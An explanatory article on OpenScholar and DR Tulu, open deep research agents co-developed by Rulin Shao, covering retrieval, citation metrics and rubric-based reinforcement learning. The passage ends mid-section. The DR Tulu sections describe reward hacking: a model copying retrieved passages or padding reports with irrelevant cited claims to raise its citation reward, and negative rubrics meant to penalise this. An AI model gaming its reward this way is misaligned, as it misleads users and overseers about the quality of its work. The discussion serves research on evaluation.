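# Rulin Shao's work on open deep research agents: OpenScholar and DR Tulu

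## What are open deep research agents, and what did Rulin Shao contribute?

A deep research model is a language model that plans, searches several times and writes a long answer with citations. It is also called an agent because it chooses its own next step. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer deep research models for questions that no single web page answers, but they don't disclose how they train them. Research groups have built open alternatives that outsiders can download, inspect and retrain.

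Rulin Shao, a PhD researcher at the University of Washington, worked on two open deep research agents with colleagues there and at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit institute in Seattle. OpenScholar, which Akari Asai led, answers questions about the scientific literature. It came out as a preprint in November 2024 and in *Nature* in February 2026. DR Tulu, which Shao and Asai led together, followed in November 2025. The team trained this small model, with 8 billion parameters, directly on long research questions rather than the short factual ones used to train earlier open models. Both projects had to deal with the fact that long answers full of citations are easy to produce but laborious to check.

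### From a question to a cited report

One example question in the OpenScholar preprint, from physics, is how to cool the motion of a levitated nanoparticle, a speck of matter that a laser beam holds in place.

The simplest way to get a sourced answer from a language model is retrieval-augmented generation. A search component goes through a datastore, the indexed collection of text passages that the system can draw on, and hands the best matches to the model as material for its answer. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, write the standard form as

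y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

where the retriever R finds passages in the datastore D for the question x, and the generator G turns question and passages into an answer y with citations C. There is one search, and it happens before the model has written a word. If the passages cover only one cooling method, the answer probably will too. OpenScholar adds rounds of self-criticism and further searching to this scheme, but in an order that its designers fixed in advance.

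A deep research model decides the order of its steps as it works. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with four kinds of action, called think, tool, answer and cite. On the nanoparticle question, the model might start by writing a short plan to find the main cooling methods and then compare them. It then calls a tool, such as a paper search for "feedback cooling levitated nanoparticle", and the software adds the paragraphs it finds to the text the model is working from. The question, plan, query and results together are the input for the next step. If one of those paragraphs mentions optical cavities, the model can run a second search on cavity cooling, which the original query would have missed. When it stops searching, it writes the report and wraps each claim in a tag containing the identifier of its source. One complete attempt, including the searches and final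 answer, is called a rollout.

The expert who answered this question for Asai's team named two methods and cited a paper for each. One is feedback cooling, which relies on measuring the particle's position in real time. The other is levitating the particle in an optical cavity and cooling it by coherent scattering. A good machine-written report would discuss the same methods at greater length and with many more references. On one benchmark of literature questions, DR Tulu averaged about four tool calls and 36 citations per answer. Both projects needed a way to score citations automatically because few readers will check that many by hand.

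### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the nanoparticle report contains four statements that need a source. The first has one citation, which supports it. The second has three citations, but only one supports it, and the other two are about something else. The third has one citation that supports it, and the fourth has none.

Citation recall looks at the statements: how far do the cited sources back the ones that need backing? Here the answer is three out of four, or 75%. Citation precision looks at the citations: how far do they bear on the statements they are attached to? There are five, and three of them do, which makes 60%. Citation F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

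F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A report with one perfectly cited claim and nineteen uncited ones has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. Their ordinary average is 52.5%, but F1 is below 10%.

A separate language model, called a judge model, scores the citations by comparing each statement with the text of its source. The two projects test precision differently. For DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues ask whether the cited source supports the statement. For OpenScholar, Asai and colleagues also ask whether removing the citation would weaken the support for the statement. They score each sentence separately, which they acknowledge can be too strict because a sentence without a citation often depends on the one next to it.

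### Three things called "citation accuracy"

All of these numbers measure whether the source supports the sentence. People also use "citation accuracy" for at least two other properties, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

The most basic requirement is that the cited work exists. When Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, answer from memory and list its references, it made up citations in 78–90% of cases across fields such as computer science and biomedicine. Made-up citations are the easiest fault to catch, because a program can look up the title. A system can also largely avoid them by citing only passages it has just retrieved, since those come from documents it has on hand.

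The hardest thing to measure is whether the answer cites the right paper. Suppose the claim about cavity cooling cites a later article that mentions the technique only in passing in its introduction. The article exists and supports the claim, so the citation satisfies both precision and recall. A physicist would still object, because the reader never learns of the experiment that established the technique. Citation F1 doesn't detect this problem. It needs no reference answer, which makes it easy to apply to thousands of questions but also means that it doesn't compare the citations with what an expert would have cited. Asai and colleagues have some evidence of the problem from their human reviewers, who found that OpenScholar does not consistently retrieve the most representative or relevant papers.

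The preprint's abstract mixes two of these senses in one sentence, which contrasts GPT-4o's 78–90% rate of invented citations with OpenScholar's "citation accuracy on par with human experts". The percentage measures whether the cited papers exist. The comparison with experts, going by the definition later in the paper, uses F1, which measures whether citations support the claims. Both statements may well be true, but the two measures aren't directly comparable.

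### Why a long report is hard to reward

Language models usually learn a task like this in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates examples, which here are complete search sessions with their final answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and receives a score for each. Training then adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, so what it learns depends on where the scores come from.

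Answers to some tasks are simple to grade. For a question like "Which element has atomic number 74?", the trainer stores the answer "tungsten" and a program compares the reply with it. If the reply is "wolfram", another name for tungsten, a judge model given the stored answer can recognize the match. Training on tasks with answers that a machine can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has worked well for mathematics and code.

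A common way to turn such scores into learning is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model makes several rollouts for the same question, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Say four rollouts score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the first two become more likely, the fourth less likely, and the third stays roughly where it was. The standard version also divides each distance from the average by the spread of the group. If all four score the same there is nothing to learn from, so a reward is useful only if it separates the model's better attempts from its worse ones. (The method comes from *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper whose first author, Zhihong Shao, is a different person from Rulin Shao.)

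Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train DR Tulu, but a report on nanoparticles can't be scored like a short answer such as "tungsten", by comparing it with a stored correct answer. Two excellent reports might have hardly a sentence in common, and the question doesn't specify whether the reader wants theory, laboratory practice or a list of records. The content is also hard to check, because a judge model that relies on its training may lack information about the papers the report cites.

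Many builders of open systems avoided this obstacle. Search-R1, for example, learned to search through GRPO training on mostly short questions, in the hope that the skill would extend to long answers. That looks doubtful, because when Shao and colleagues removed the long-form examples from DR Tulu's fine-tuning data, leaving only the short ones, results fell substantially on all four of their long-form benchmarks.

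The alternative is to score a report against rubrics, which are written criteria specific to the question. A rubric for the nanoparticle report might require it to explain cooling by coherent scattering. A judge model scores the report on each rubric, and the scores add up to a reward. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model gains reward through behaviour the reward was not meant to encourage. For instance, copying retrieved passages word for word can raise citation precision but makes for a poor report. DR Tulu's training method, Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER), addresses both problems by generating new rubrics from the model's own rollouts throughout training.

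### What "open" covers

People call a system "open" whether its developers release the weights, training data, code and datastore or only some of these. The weights are enough to run a model, but finding out why it behaves as it does, or training a changed version, also requires the data and the training code. Shao and colleagues compared which of these parts were available for the open deep research models of 2025. Search-R1 and ASearcher came with weights, data and code for both training and evaluation. For WebExplorer and for Tongyi DeepResearch, a much larger model from Alibaba, only the weights and the evaluation code were available.

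According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar's model checkpoints, retrieval index and data are free for anyone to use, and Asai's team had published the code with the preprint. But the system, as Asai's team describes it, also sends queries to the Semantic Scholar service and a commercial web search engine, so someone who downloads the datastore can reproduce only part of its searching.

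Shao and colleagues released DR Tulu's weights, data and code. There is no datastore to release because the model searches through live services, so the same question may bring up different pages a year later. Its development also relied heavily on closed models. GPT-5 produced the example sessions for fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini did the judging. Outsiders can read everything those models contributed to the released data, but repeating the training exactly depends on OpenAI continuing to offer them.

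### Shao's part in the two projects

Shao studied mathematics at Xi'an Jiaotong University and earned a master's degree in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. She joined Amazon Web Services in January 2023 to work on pretraining language models, and that September she began her doctorate at the University of Washington under Pang Wei Koh and Luke Zettlemoyer. In a version of her homepage from her second year at Washington, Shao gives her main interest as the interplay of information retrieval and generative models, and mentions a post as a visiting researcher at Meta from September 2024. The DR Tulu paper of November 2025 lists the University of Washington as her only affiliation.

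Her work on datastores came before both systems. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the collection a model searches grows but the model stays the same. They built MassiveDS, a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). More than four fifths is general web text, and the rest comes from books, scientific papers, code and other specialised sources. Building a separate index for every size and mixture would have taken too much computation, so they searched the full collection once, kept a long list of results for each query, and then filtered and thinned those lists. This cut the computation by more than a factor of ten.

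Larger datastores improved performance, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest size. On two sets of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, searching fewer than 100 billion tokens, outperformed the 13-billion version without retrieval. The benefit was smaller on tasks that required reasoning. Results on medical exam questions were mixed, and the smaller model with retrieval did not outperform the larger one. Shao and colleagues released the passages, the index and the code.

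OpenScholar builds directly on the MassiveDS study. Asai and colleagues cite it as their reason for wanting a large and varied set of papers and for cutting each paper into blocks of about 250 words. Its support for using a large and varied set is somewhat indirect, because Shao's experiments measured how well models predict text, including scientific papers, and how well they answer short or multiple-choice questions. The study did not test long answers with citations.

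In the OpenScholar preprint an asterisk marks Jacqueline He and Shao as equal contributors, in alphabetical order, after Asai. Nature Asia (2026) gives the same order of names for the *Nature* version. Asai is the sole project lead. The preprint's contribution statement credits Shao with work on:

- the development of the system and of its public demo
- the index of the datastore, where her name comes first
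- the training and evaluation of the retrievers
- the collection of ScholarQA-Multi, a set of questions with expert-written answers
- the results and the code

Judging by the contribution entries, Shao worked mostly on retrieval for OpenScholar. They do not list her under the project's original conception, the training of the language model (Asai and Weijia Shi), or the design of the benchmark and human evaluation.

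By 2025 Shao was also working on rewards, and that year she was first author of *Spurious Rewards*, a paper on training signals in RLVR. DR Tulu combines the two lines of work. She is one of its four joint first authors, with Asai, Shannon Zejiang Shen and Hamish Ivison, and one of its two project leads, with Asai. The contribution statement credits Shao, Ivison and Shen with developing the RLER method. It also lists Shao, among others, for the data, training, infrastructure and evaluations. The only technical part that doesn't list her is GeneticDiseasesQA, a test on disease-causing gene variants, which Molly Park and Samuel Finlayson created.

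## How does OpenScholar work, and how accurate are its citations?

Akari Asai's team first tried pairing a language model with Google's search data. Asai recalls that the model might cite a single paper or a random blog post (University of Washington, *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources*, 2026). So the team built OpenScholar around a datastore of scientific papers.

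### From 45 million papers to ten passages

The datastore covers 45 million open-access papers up to October 2024. Asai and colleagues split each paper's text into 250-word blocks and attached the paper's title to each block, which gave 234 million passages. They used an earlier version of the datastore, which stops in January 2023, for their evaluations.

Comparing a question closely with 234 million passages would take too long, so OpenScholar starts with a rough search. The retriever, a small model with 110 million parameters, has already turned every passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. It does the same to the question, and the software picks the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Two outside services add candidates. The language model extracts keywords from the question, and Semantic Scholar returns the ten most-cited papers for each keyword.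 You.com, a commercial search engine, adds ten results from academic sites such as PubMed.

Many of these passages share the question's topic without helping to answer it. A second small model, the reranker, takes the question and each passage together and scores how well they match. To train it, the team had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, rate passages from 1 to 5 against made-up questions. They used the 4s and 5s as good examples and the 1s and 2s as bad ones, and discarded the 3s. The final ranking also uses citation counts and allows at most three passages from one paper. For a question that needs several papers, such as the one on cooling a levitated nanoparticle, the language model receives the top ten passages.

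### Draft, feedback and citation check

The model writes a draft with citation numbers that point to the passages. It then writes up to three sentences of feedback on the draft. In one example from the preprint, the feedback is that the answer covers results on only one type of task and should add others. When something is missing, the model also writes a new search query, and the retrieval steps run again. The model then revises the answer, addressing one piece of feedback at a time.

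Finally, the model goes through the statements that need a source. Where one is missing, it looks for support among the retrieved passages and adds a citation. So the model writes some claims before it finds a source for them.

The pipeline can use different language models for the writing. Asai's team tested it with GPT-4o (OpenScholar-GPT-4o), Llama 3.1 70B, and their own small model, OpenScholar-8B.

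### How the pipeline trained the 8B model

To make training data for the small model, the team ran the pipeline with Llama 3.1 70B as the writer. That model generated literature questions from the abstracts of 10,000 papers and answered them. It then compared each first draft with the final version and kept the better one. It kept the first draft in about 20% of cases, because revision had over-edited the text or made it repetitive. The team discarded any answer that the model rated below 4.5 out of 5 for either organisation or factual and citation accuracy.

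To make OpenScholar-8B, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of answering questions, criticising drafts and revising drafts in response to criticism. They mixed in general and scientific instruction data, for a total of 130,135 examples, and trained for two passes. They used supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, on text that a larger model had generated and filtered, so any weak citations that got past its filtering were also in the training data.

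### ScholarQABench and the correctness scores

The team also built the benchmark, ScholarQABench. It combines three existing datasets about single papers with 2,967 new questions, most of which require several papers to answer. Of the new questions, 2,759 are in biomedicine and neuroscience and have no reference answers, so the team could score only the citations. Another 108, called ScholarQA-Multi, have answers written by experts, who spent almost an hour on each one. The last 100, called ScholarQA-CS, are in computer science and have rubrics.

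To write a rubric, an expert searched the literature for about 40 minutes without AI tools and listed the "key ingredients" of a good answer, each with supporting quotes. The expert then read answers from four AI systems and could revise the list. Questions have 4.4 ingredients on average. A judge model scores how fully an answer includes each ingredient, and "must-have" ingredients count twice as much as "nice-to-have" ones. Ingredients make up 60% of the correctness score. The other 40% depends on general criteria: length, expertise, citations and quoted excerpts.

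Scores from different experts' rubrics agree less without the general criteria. Two experts wrote separate rubrics for ten questions, and the scores that four systems received under each had a correlation of 0.79 with the general criteria included and 0.60 on the ingredients alone. Asai and colleagues also acknowledge that experts often asked for background that a correct answer might not need, and that a future system could exploit such habits to score higher without giving better answers.

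According to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release on the *Nature* version, OpenScholar outperformed GPT-4o in correctness by 6.1% and PaperQA2, a literature review agent that runs on GPT-4o, by 5.5%. The preprint's results table supports these figures. OpenScholar-8B scored 51.1, GPT-4o 45.0 and PaperQA2 45.6, so the margins are points on a 100-point scale. The preprint's abstract gives margins of 5% and 7%, which seems inconsistent with the table.

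The comparison in which OpenScholar beat GPT-4o was uneven, because GPT-4o answered from memory and the score rewards citations and excerpts. When the team gave GPT-4o passages from OpenScholar's datastore, without the rest of the pipeline, it scored 52.4, slightly more than OpenScholar-8B. With the full pipeline, it scored 57.7. The comparison with PaperQA2 is more even, but Asai's team had to supply the papers themselves and had no access to licence-protected ones, which they say may have hurt PaperQA2's performance.

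### Do the cited papers exist?

OpenScholar-8B cited no invented papers in computer science or biomedicine. GPT-4o, answering from memory, listed an average of 5.74 papers per computer science answer, of which 4.52 (78.7%) did not exist. In biomedicine, 94.8% of the papers it listed did not exist, which is above the 78–90% range given in the paper's abstract.

Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that OpenScholar invented no references in these two fields, whether it used the small model or GPT-4o. This result is almost guaranteed because OpenScholar cites only passages it has retrieved, so the experiment mainly shows how search affects citations.

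GPT-4o is also a model from 2024, and its rate is a poor guide to newer models, some of which still invent many references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten newer models and found rates of invented references from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 13 models in which rates ranged from 14% to 95%. These studies used different prompts, so the percentages don't form a trend.

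### Do the citations support the claims?

The data behind the "on par with human experts" claim are in an appendix of the preprint. Asai's team ran their automatic citation check on both the experts' and the systems' answers to the 108 ScholarQA-Multi questions. The F1 scores below are calculated from the precision and recall next to them.

| Answers from | Average words | Average citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
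|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 290 | 6.0 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 579 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 37.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 167 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 42.2 | 47.0 |

On this measure, the claim holds for OpenScholar-8B, whose F1 is almost the same as the experts', but not for OpenScholar-GPT-4o, whose F1 is about five points lower than theirs. PaperQA2 scored higher than the experts, though its answers were short and had few citations.

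Experts scored only 44.4 for precision, which is odd because they chose their own sources and were told to copy out the paragraph that supported each answer. The low score probably has more to do with the check than with careless experts. A fairly small judge model checks one sentence at a time, and it can miss support that a specialist would see. If the check is that noisy, equal scores are weak evidence of equal accuracy.

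On the computer science questions, OpenScholar-8B had a citation F1 of 47.9 and PaperQA2 had 48.0. PaperQA2 was ahead in biomedicine, 56.7 to 50.8, and slightly behind in neuroscience. OpenScholar-8B's advantage over PaperQA2 is therefore its lower cost rather than better-supported citations. The team put its cost at about 0.3 cents per question, compared with 30 cents to $2.30 for PaperQA2.

OpenScholar did far worse in an outside test by Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). *DeepScholar-Bench* evaluated how well systems wrote the related-work sections of 63 computer science papers. OpenScholar's citation precision was 1%, and its cited sources fully supported only 13.8% of sentences. Patel's team ran the pipeline with Llama 4 Scout, a general model from Meta, so the result doesn't apply directly to the trained OpenScholar-8B. The papers also dated from April to June 2025, after OpenScholar's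 datastore ends, and OpenScholar's web search could reach only one preprint server.

Even so, a change of model doesn't easily explain a fall from around 40% to 1%. OpenScholar covered more of the essential facts than any other system that Patel's team ran with Llama 4 Scout, which would be strange if almost none of its sources were any good. The scoring code may have failed to match many of OpenScholar's citations to their sources, though Patel and colleagues do not report such a fault.

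### Which parts of the pipeline matter

Asai's team removed one component at a time and scored the answers to the computer science questions again. The table shows citation F1.

| Version | OpenScholar-8B | OpenScholar-GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 47.9 | 39.5 |
| Without reranking | 28.2 | 22.9 |
| Without feedback | 50.2 | 31.0 |
| Without citation check | 44.0 | 30.6 |
| Without special training | 42.3 | – |

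Reranking matters far more than any other part of the pipeline. Without it, the model has to write from passages that are often irrelevant, and its citations get worse. The full pipeline also improves results more than training does. An untrained Llama 3.1 8B given passages from the datastore had an F1 of 26.1. The full pipeline raised that to 42.3, and training added another 5.6 points.

Feedback helped GPT-4o but not the smaller OpenScholar-8B, whose F1 rose by 2.3 points when the team removed the feedback step. On 100 questions, that difference could be noise. Feedback may not have helped OpenScholar-8B because it had trained on answers produced with feedback, so that it would write well without the extra rounds. Removing the step also barely changed the model's correctness, so its users could probably skip feedback to save time.

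Training also helped the 8B model use more passages. As their number increased, the untrained model's citation F1 fell as low as 10, while the trained model's stayed around 40.

### Are they the right papers?

Citation F1 doesn't measure how well OpenScholar chooses which papers to cite. The best evidence on that comes from experts who compared its answers with human ones. On the nanoparticle question, the evaluator preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer for its detail, but objected that it cited theoretical papers when introducing experimental techniques and that some of its sources were not the most representative in the field. Other evaluators found some of the suggested papers outdated. This is unsurprising, since the datastore stopped in January 2023 and the question writers were asked in 2024 for topics from the latest literature. Asai and colleagues suggest using citation networks and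 publication dates to improve the search.

*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) casts doubt on measuring this by counting how many of an expert's references a system finds. A judge model rated only 51% of the references in human-written papers as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of those the best automatic rankers chose. However, a model that rates topical relevance may undervalue a paper that authors cite for introducing a method.

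OpenScholar's choice of papers can also change from one run to the next, because its model generates text partly at random and its outside search results can change. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, tested Asta, an Ai2 research assistant whose report writer was developed from OpenScholar. They asked it ten questions and repeated them four days later. Between 34% and 95% of the original references reappeared, depending on the question. Asta is a different system, so these figures don't apply to OpenScholar.

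### Did experts prefer OpenScholar's answers?

Sixteen experts compared machine-written and human-written answers to the 108 ScholarQA-Multi questions. Twelve of them had also written answers for the study, but none judged answers to their own questions.

| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
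| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

The 51% that news reports quote for OpenScholar-8B is a clear lead over the experts because the rest includes ties. The lead is mostly due to coverage. On a five-point scale, OpenScholar-8B scored 0.7 higher than the experts for coverage, but 0.3 lower for organisation and 0.4 lower for relevance. Straying from the question seems to be a common weakness. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which examines the successor to ScholarQA-CS, reports that deep research systems go off topic more often than they make things up.

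OpenScholar's answers may cover more simply because they are longer. In the preprint, OpenScholar-8B's answers were 2.0 times as long as the experts', and OpenScholar-GPT-4o's were 2.4 times as long. Times Higher Education quotes averages from the *Nature* version of 706 and 1,447 words for the two OpenScholar systems and 424 for the experts, so the higher average is more than three times the experts'.

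Asai's team tested whether answer length explained the evaluators' preferences by having GPT-4o condense OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers to 50 questions to an average of 333 words. Evaluators preferred the short version or called it a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers, so length alone doesn't explain OpenScholar-GPT-4o's result. The team did not run the same test on OpenScholar-8B, whose lead was much smaller.

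The study does not show that OpenScholar's citations are accurate. Evaluators spent about five minutes on each comparison, and the team acknowledges that they may have judged the writing more than the facts or sources. The experts liked OpenScholar-GPT-4o best even though its citations scored worse than their own. People who prefer a system's short answers also may not prefer its full literature reviews. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two specialised review-writing systems, Open Deep Research and SurveyForge, received lower ratings than human drafts on all five dimensions.

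### Reception and use

Asai and colleagues warn that OpenScholar's answers, especially those from the 8B model, may contain factual errors and unsupported statements. They also say that their results may not apply to fields outside the study or to fields where fewer papers are open access, and they do not claim that systems like OpenScholar can fully automate literature reviews.

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, points out in his May 2026 review, *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, that the comparison models were already obsolete by then. Nobody had tested OpenScholar against GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or commercial tools such as Gemini Deep Research, so he considers it unclear whether a specialised system still has an advantage.

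The public demo has attracted more than 30,000 users and nearly 90,000 questions, according to Times Higher Education. Other researchers have built OpenScholar into their own software. One example is *Medea* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent that looks for drug targets in data on gene activity. It finds studies through Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, screens them for relevance, and has OpenScholar write the summaries. A panel of language models then weighs the summaries against the results of the data analysis. When Sui's team restricted Medea to the literature, it declined to answer in 77.6% of cases on average, because little research exists on targets in specific cell types.

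## How does DR Tulu turn the quality of a long report into a reward?

Shao's team reused OpenScholar's user questions and its way of checking citations in DR Tulu. They drew training questions from 55,000 that users had asked the OpenScholar demo about the scientific literature, and from 24,000 conversations in Search Arena, a public collection of exchanges between people and language models with web search. GPT-5 rated each question from 1 to 5 for how much searching, planning and synthesis it demanded. The team kept those that rated highly enough, about 20% of the OpenScholar questions and 10% of the Search Arena ones.

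Asai's team used citation F1 only to evaluate OpenScholar's finished answers. DR Tulu applies a similar check to the answers the model writes during training, and the result forms part of the reward. This rewards the model for citing well, but it can also reward ways of passing the check without citing well.

### The case against short questions and fixed rubrics

Shao and colleagues regard the short questions used to train earlier open models as a poor proxy for research. Rewarding a model for a correct short answer, such as "tungsten", can teach it to search, but not to decide which findings belong in a report or what to do when two sources disagree.

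They also object to rubrics that stay the same throughout training, because a long answer can be good or bad in more ways than a short list covers. Ai2 likewise said in its announcement of DR Tulu that static rubrics "can't capture the full range of response quality" (quoted in Price, 2025, *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) Releases DR-Tulu*).

Rubrics that a language model writes from memory also tend to be vague, because the model can't include findings it has never encountered. Shao and colleagues call a rubric assertive if it specifies what the answer should contain, as in "mention benchmarks A and B", and descriptive if it only names a topic, as in "discuss benchmarks". A model can satisfy a descriptive rubric with a passing mention or even an invented fact. Only 22% of the rubrics written from memory were assertive, compared with 56% of those written after a search.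 The assertive rubrics were nearly all factually correct either way (94% and 97%), so searching mainly made the rubrics more specific. These figures are approximate because a version of GPT-4o with web search classified and checked the rubrics.

### Learning to search by imitation

Reinforcement learning works only if some of the model's attempts are already good. DR Tulu started as Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that could not yet plan a search or cite in the required format, so the team began with supervised fine-tuning on about 16,000 examples. Roughly 10,000 of them end in long answers. The rest are short factual questions, which keep the model from writing a report when a name or number is enough.

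GPT-5 produced most of the example sessions, using web search, paper search and a browser. OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-5's internal reasoning, so the team prompted the model to write a substitute explanation before each step. DR Tulu learned to plan from these explanations, which may differ from how GPT-5 actually chose its searches. Another 1,000 examples came from reports by Ai2 ScholarQA, which gathers all its sources before writing. GPT-4.1 made up a search query for each section of those reports to make them look like the product of several searches.

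The team discarded wrong short answers and sessions with formatting errors. They did not filter the long answers for quality in the same way, so this stage taught the model the form of a cited report more reliably than its substance. The stage took 136 GPU-hours, and the reinforcement learning that followed took about 9,700 GPU-hours over 25 days.

The team used only long-form questions for that second stage. About 5,000 were new ones from OpenScholar and Search Arena. Another 4,000 were medical and scientific questions that *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already paired with fixed rubrics.

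### One training step

RLER first uses each question from OpenScholar or Search Arena as a search query and passes the top ten results to a language model, which writes the initial rubrics. This model is GPT-4.1 according to the main text of the DR Tulu paper, but the smaller GPT-4.1-mini according to an appendix. It is told to write at least five essential requirements, each tied to a retrieved passage. For the nanoparticle question, one might be that the answer explains cooling by coherent scattering. The initial rubrics remain in use until training ends. The 4,000 questions from Gunjal's team keep their original rubrics instead of search-based ones.

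Each training step covers 32 questions. For each one:

1. The model makes eight rollouts, with up to ten tool calls in each.
2. GPT-4.1 receives the question, the current rubrics and all eight rollouts, including the passages they retrieved. It writes up to five new rubrics, or none if the current ones are enough. Positive rubrics describe a strength or a relevant finding that the current rubrics miss, and negative rubrics describe a fault.
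3. The judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each final answer on every rubric, old and new.
4. The software adds smaller rewards for citations, searching and format.
5. GRPO makes the rollouts with above-average rewards more likely.
6. The software removes every evolving rubric on which all eight answers scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps the five with the largest spread of scores.

The last step exists because GRPO learns only from differences between rollouts. Among rubrics that separate the answers, the ranking favours even splits. A rubric that four of the eight answers satisfy has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that a single answer satisfies has 0.33. So if one rollout finds an important paper that the other seven miss, a rubric about that paper may be dropped in favour of one about a strength that more of the answers share.

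Negative rubrics have a similar limit. If all eight answers share a fault, they all get the same score on the rubric against it, and the rubric is dropped. The rubric can therefore train the model only while some answers avoid the fault. It is also dropped once the model stops making the fault, so GPT-4.1 has to identify the fault again if it comes back.

The rubrics for any one question also have few chances to evolve. The training run in the paper had 1,900 steps, or 6.8 passes through the questions, so each question came up about seven times, with one chance to revise its rubrics each time.

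### Scoring an answer

The judge model gives an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each rubric, depending on how far the answer meets it. Each rubric r has a weight w, which is negative if the rubric describes a fault. The score of answer y to question x is

S(x, y) = Σ wₖ · Judge(rₖ, y) ÷ Σ (positive wₖ)

Suppose the nanoparticle question has three rubrics, with weights chosen here for illustration:

| Rubric | Weight | Judge's score | Weight × score |
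|---|---|---|---|
| Explains cooling by coherent scattering | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Compares the limits of feedback and cavity cooling | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pads the report with irrelevant statements | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The score is (2 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ (2 + 1) = 0.5. Without the padding, it would be 0.83. The divisor includes only positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive rubric and has none of the faults scores 1.

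Negative rubrics work only if the judge model gives a high score when the fault is present. The judge is told to rate how "appropriate" the response is based on the criterion, which is a little awkward here. It could give a good answer a high score even on a negative rubric, which would reverse the penalty.

### The citation reward

To score citations, the software splits the answer into claims and records which passages each one cites. The judge model then rates each cited claim on recall and precision. Recall is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't support it at all. Precision is 1 if the passages are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim without citations automatically gets a precision of 1, and its recall is 1 if it needs no source and 0 if it does.

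Each claim gets its own F1, and the reward is

0.6 × mean F1 of the claims + 0.4 × share of valid citation IDs

An ID is valid if it belongs to a passage that the model actually retrieved. Take an answer with three claims:

| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited passage fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The cited passage partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| It needs a source but has none | 0 | 1 | 0 |

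The mean F1 is 0.56. If all the IDs are valid, the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 ≈ 0.73. More than half of that comes from the valid IDs. An answer whose citations were all irrelevant would still get 0.4 if they pointed to real passages.

The precision test in DR Tulu's reward is more lenient than OpenScholar's, which penalises each citation that adds no support. DR Tulu's judge model reads all the passages cited for a claim together, so a good one can make up for irrelevant ones. The reward is also more lenient than the test Shao and colleagues use on the finished model, where a cited source must support the claim, not just be relevant to it.

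Two simpler rewards encourage the model to search and to format its output correctly. The search reward is the number of valid searches divided by three, up to a maximum of 1, so a fourth search adds nothing to the reward. The format reward gives 0.5 for marking off a final answer, 0.3 for including at least one citation and 0.2 for at least one properly formatted search query. The citation, search and format rewards all have small weights compared with the rubrics.

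### Copying and padding

Shao and colleagues name two ways a model can exploit these rewards. One is to copy retrieved passages, since a copied sentence that cites its source gets a perfect citation score.

The other is to write one overlong paragraph that satisfies the rubrics and then add many irrelevant statements with citations. This raises the citation reward because it depends on the mean F1 across all claims. If the model adds nine well-supported but irrelevant claims to the three in the table, the mean F1 rises from 0.56 to 0.89 and the citation reward from 0.73 to 0.93, even though the original three claims are no better supported than before.

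Negative rubrics are meant to catch padding and copying as they appear. If three of the eight rollouts produce padded reports, GPT-4.1 can write a rubric against padding, and those three lose points in the same training step. Since the citation reward has a small weight, the penalty can easily outweigh what the padding gained. Copying is harder to detect. GPT-4.1 receives the retrieved passages and can identify a copied sentence, but the judge model that applies the rubric receives only the question, the final answer and the criterion, so it has to infer copying from the style.

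The team switched off the citation reward after 650 of the 1,900 steps because it had stopped improving results and its many calls to the judge model greatly slowed training. This change also removed the most direct incentive for both tricks.

### A survey paper written in Python

To show the effect of negative rubrics, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, repeatedly on a single request for a comprehensive survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation. One run used only a fixed rubric, which required the answer to mention the first paper that proposed the technique. The other started with the same rubric, and RLER added new ones.

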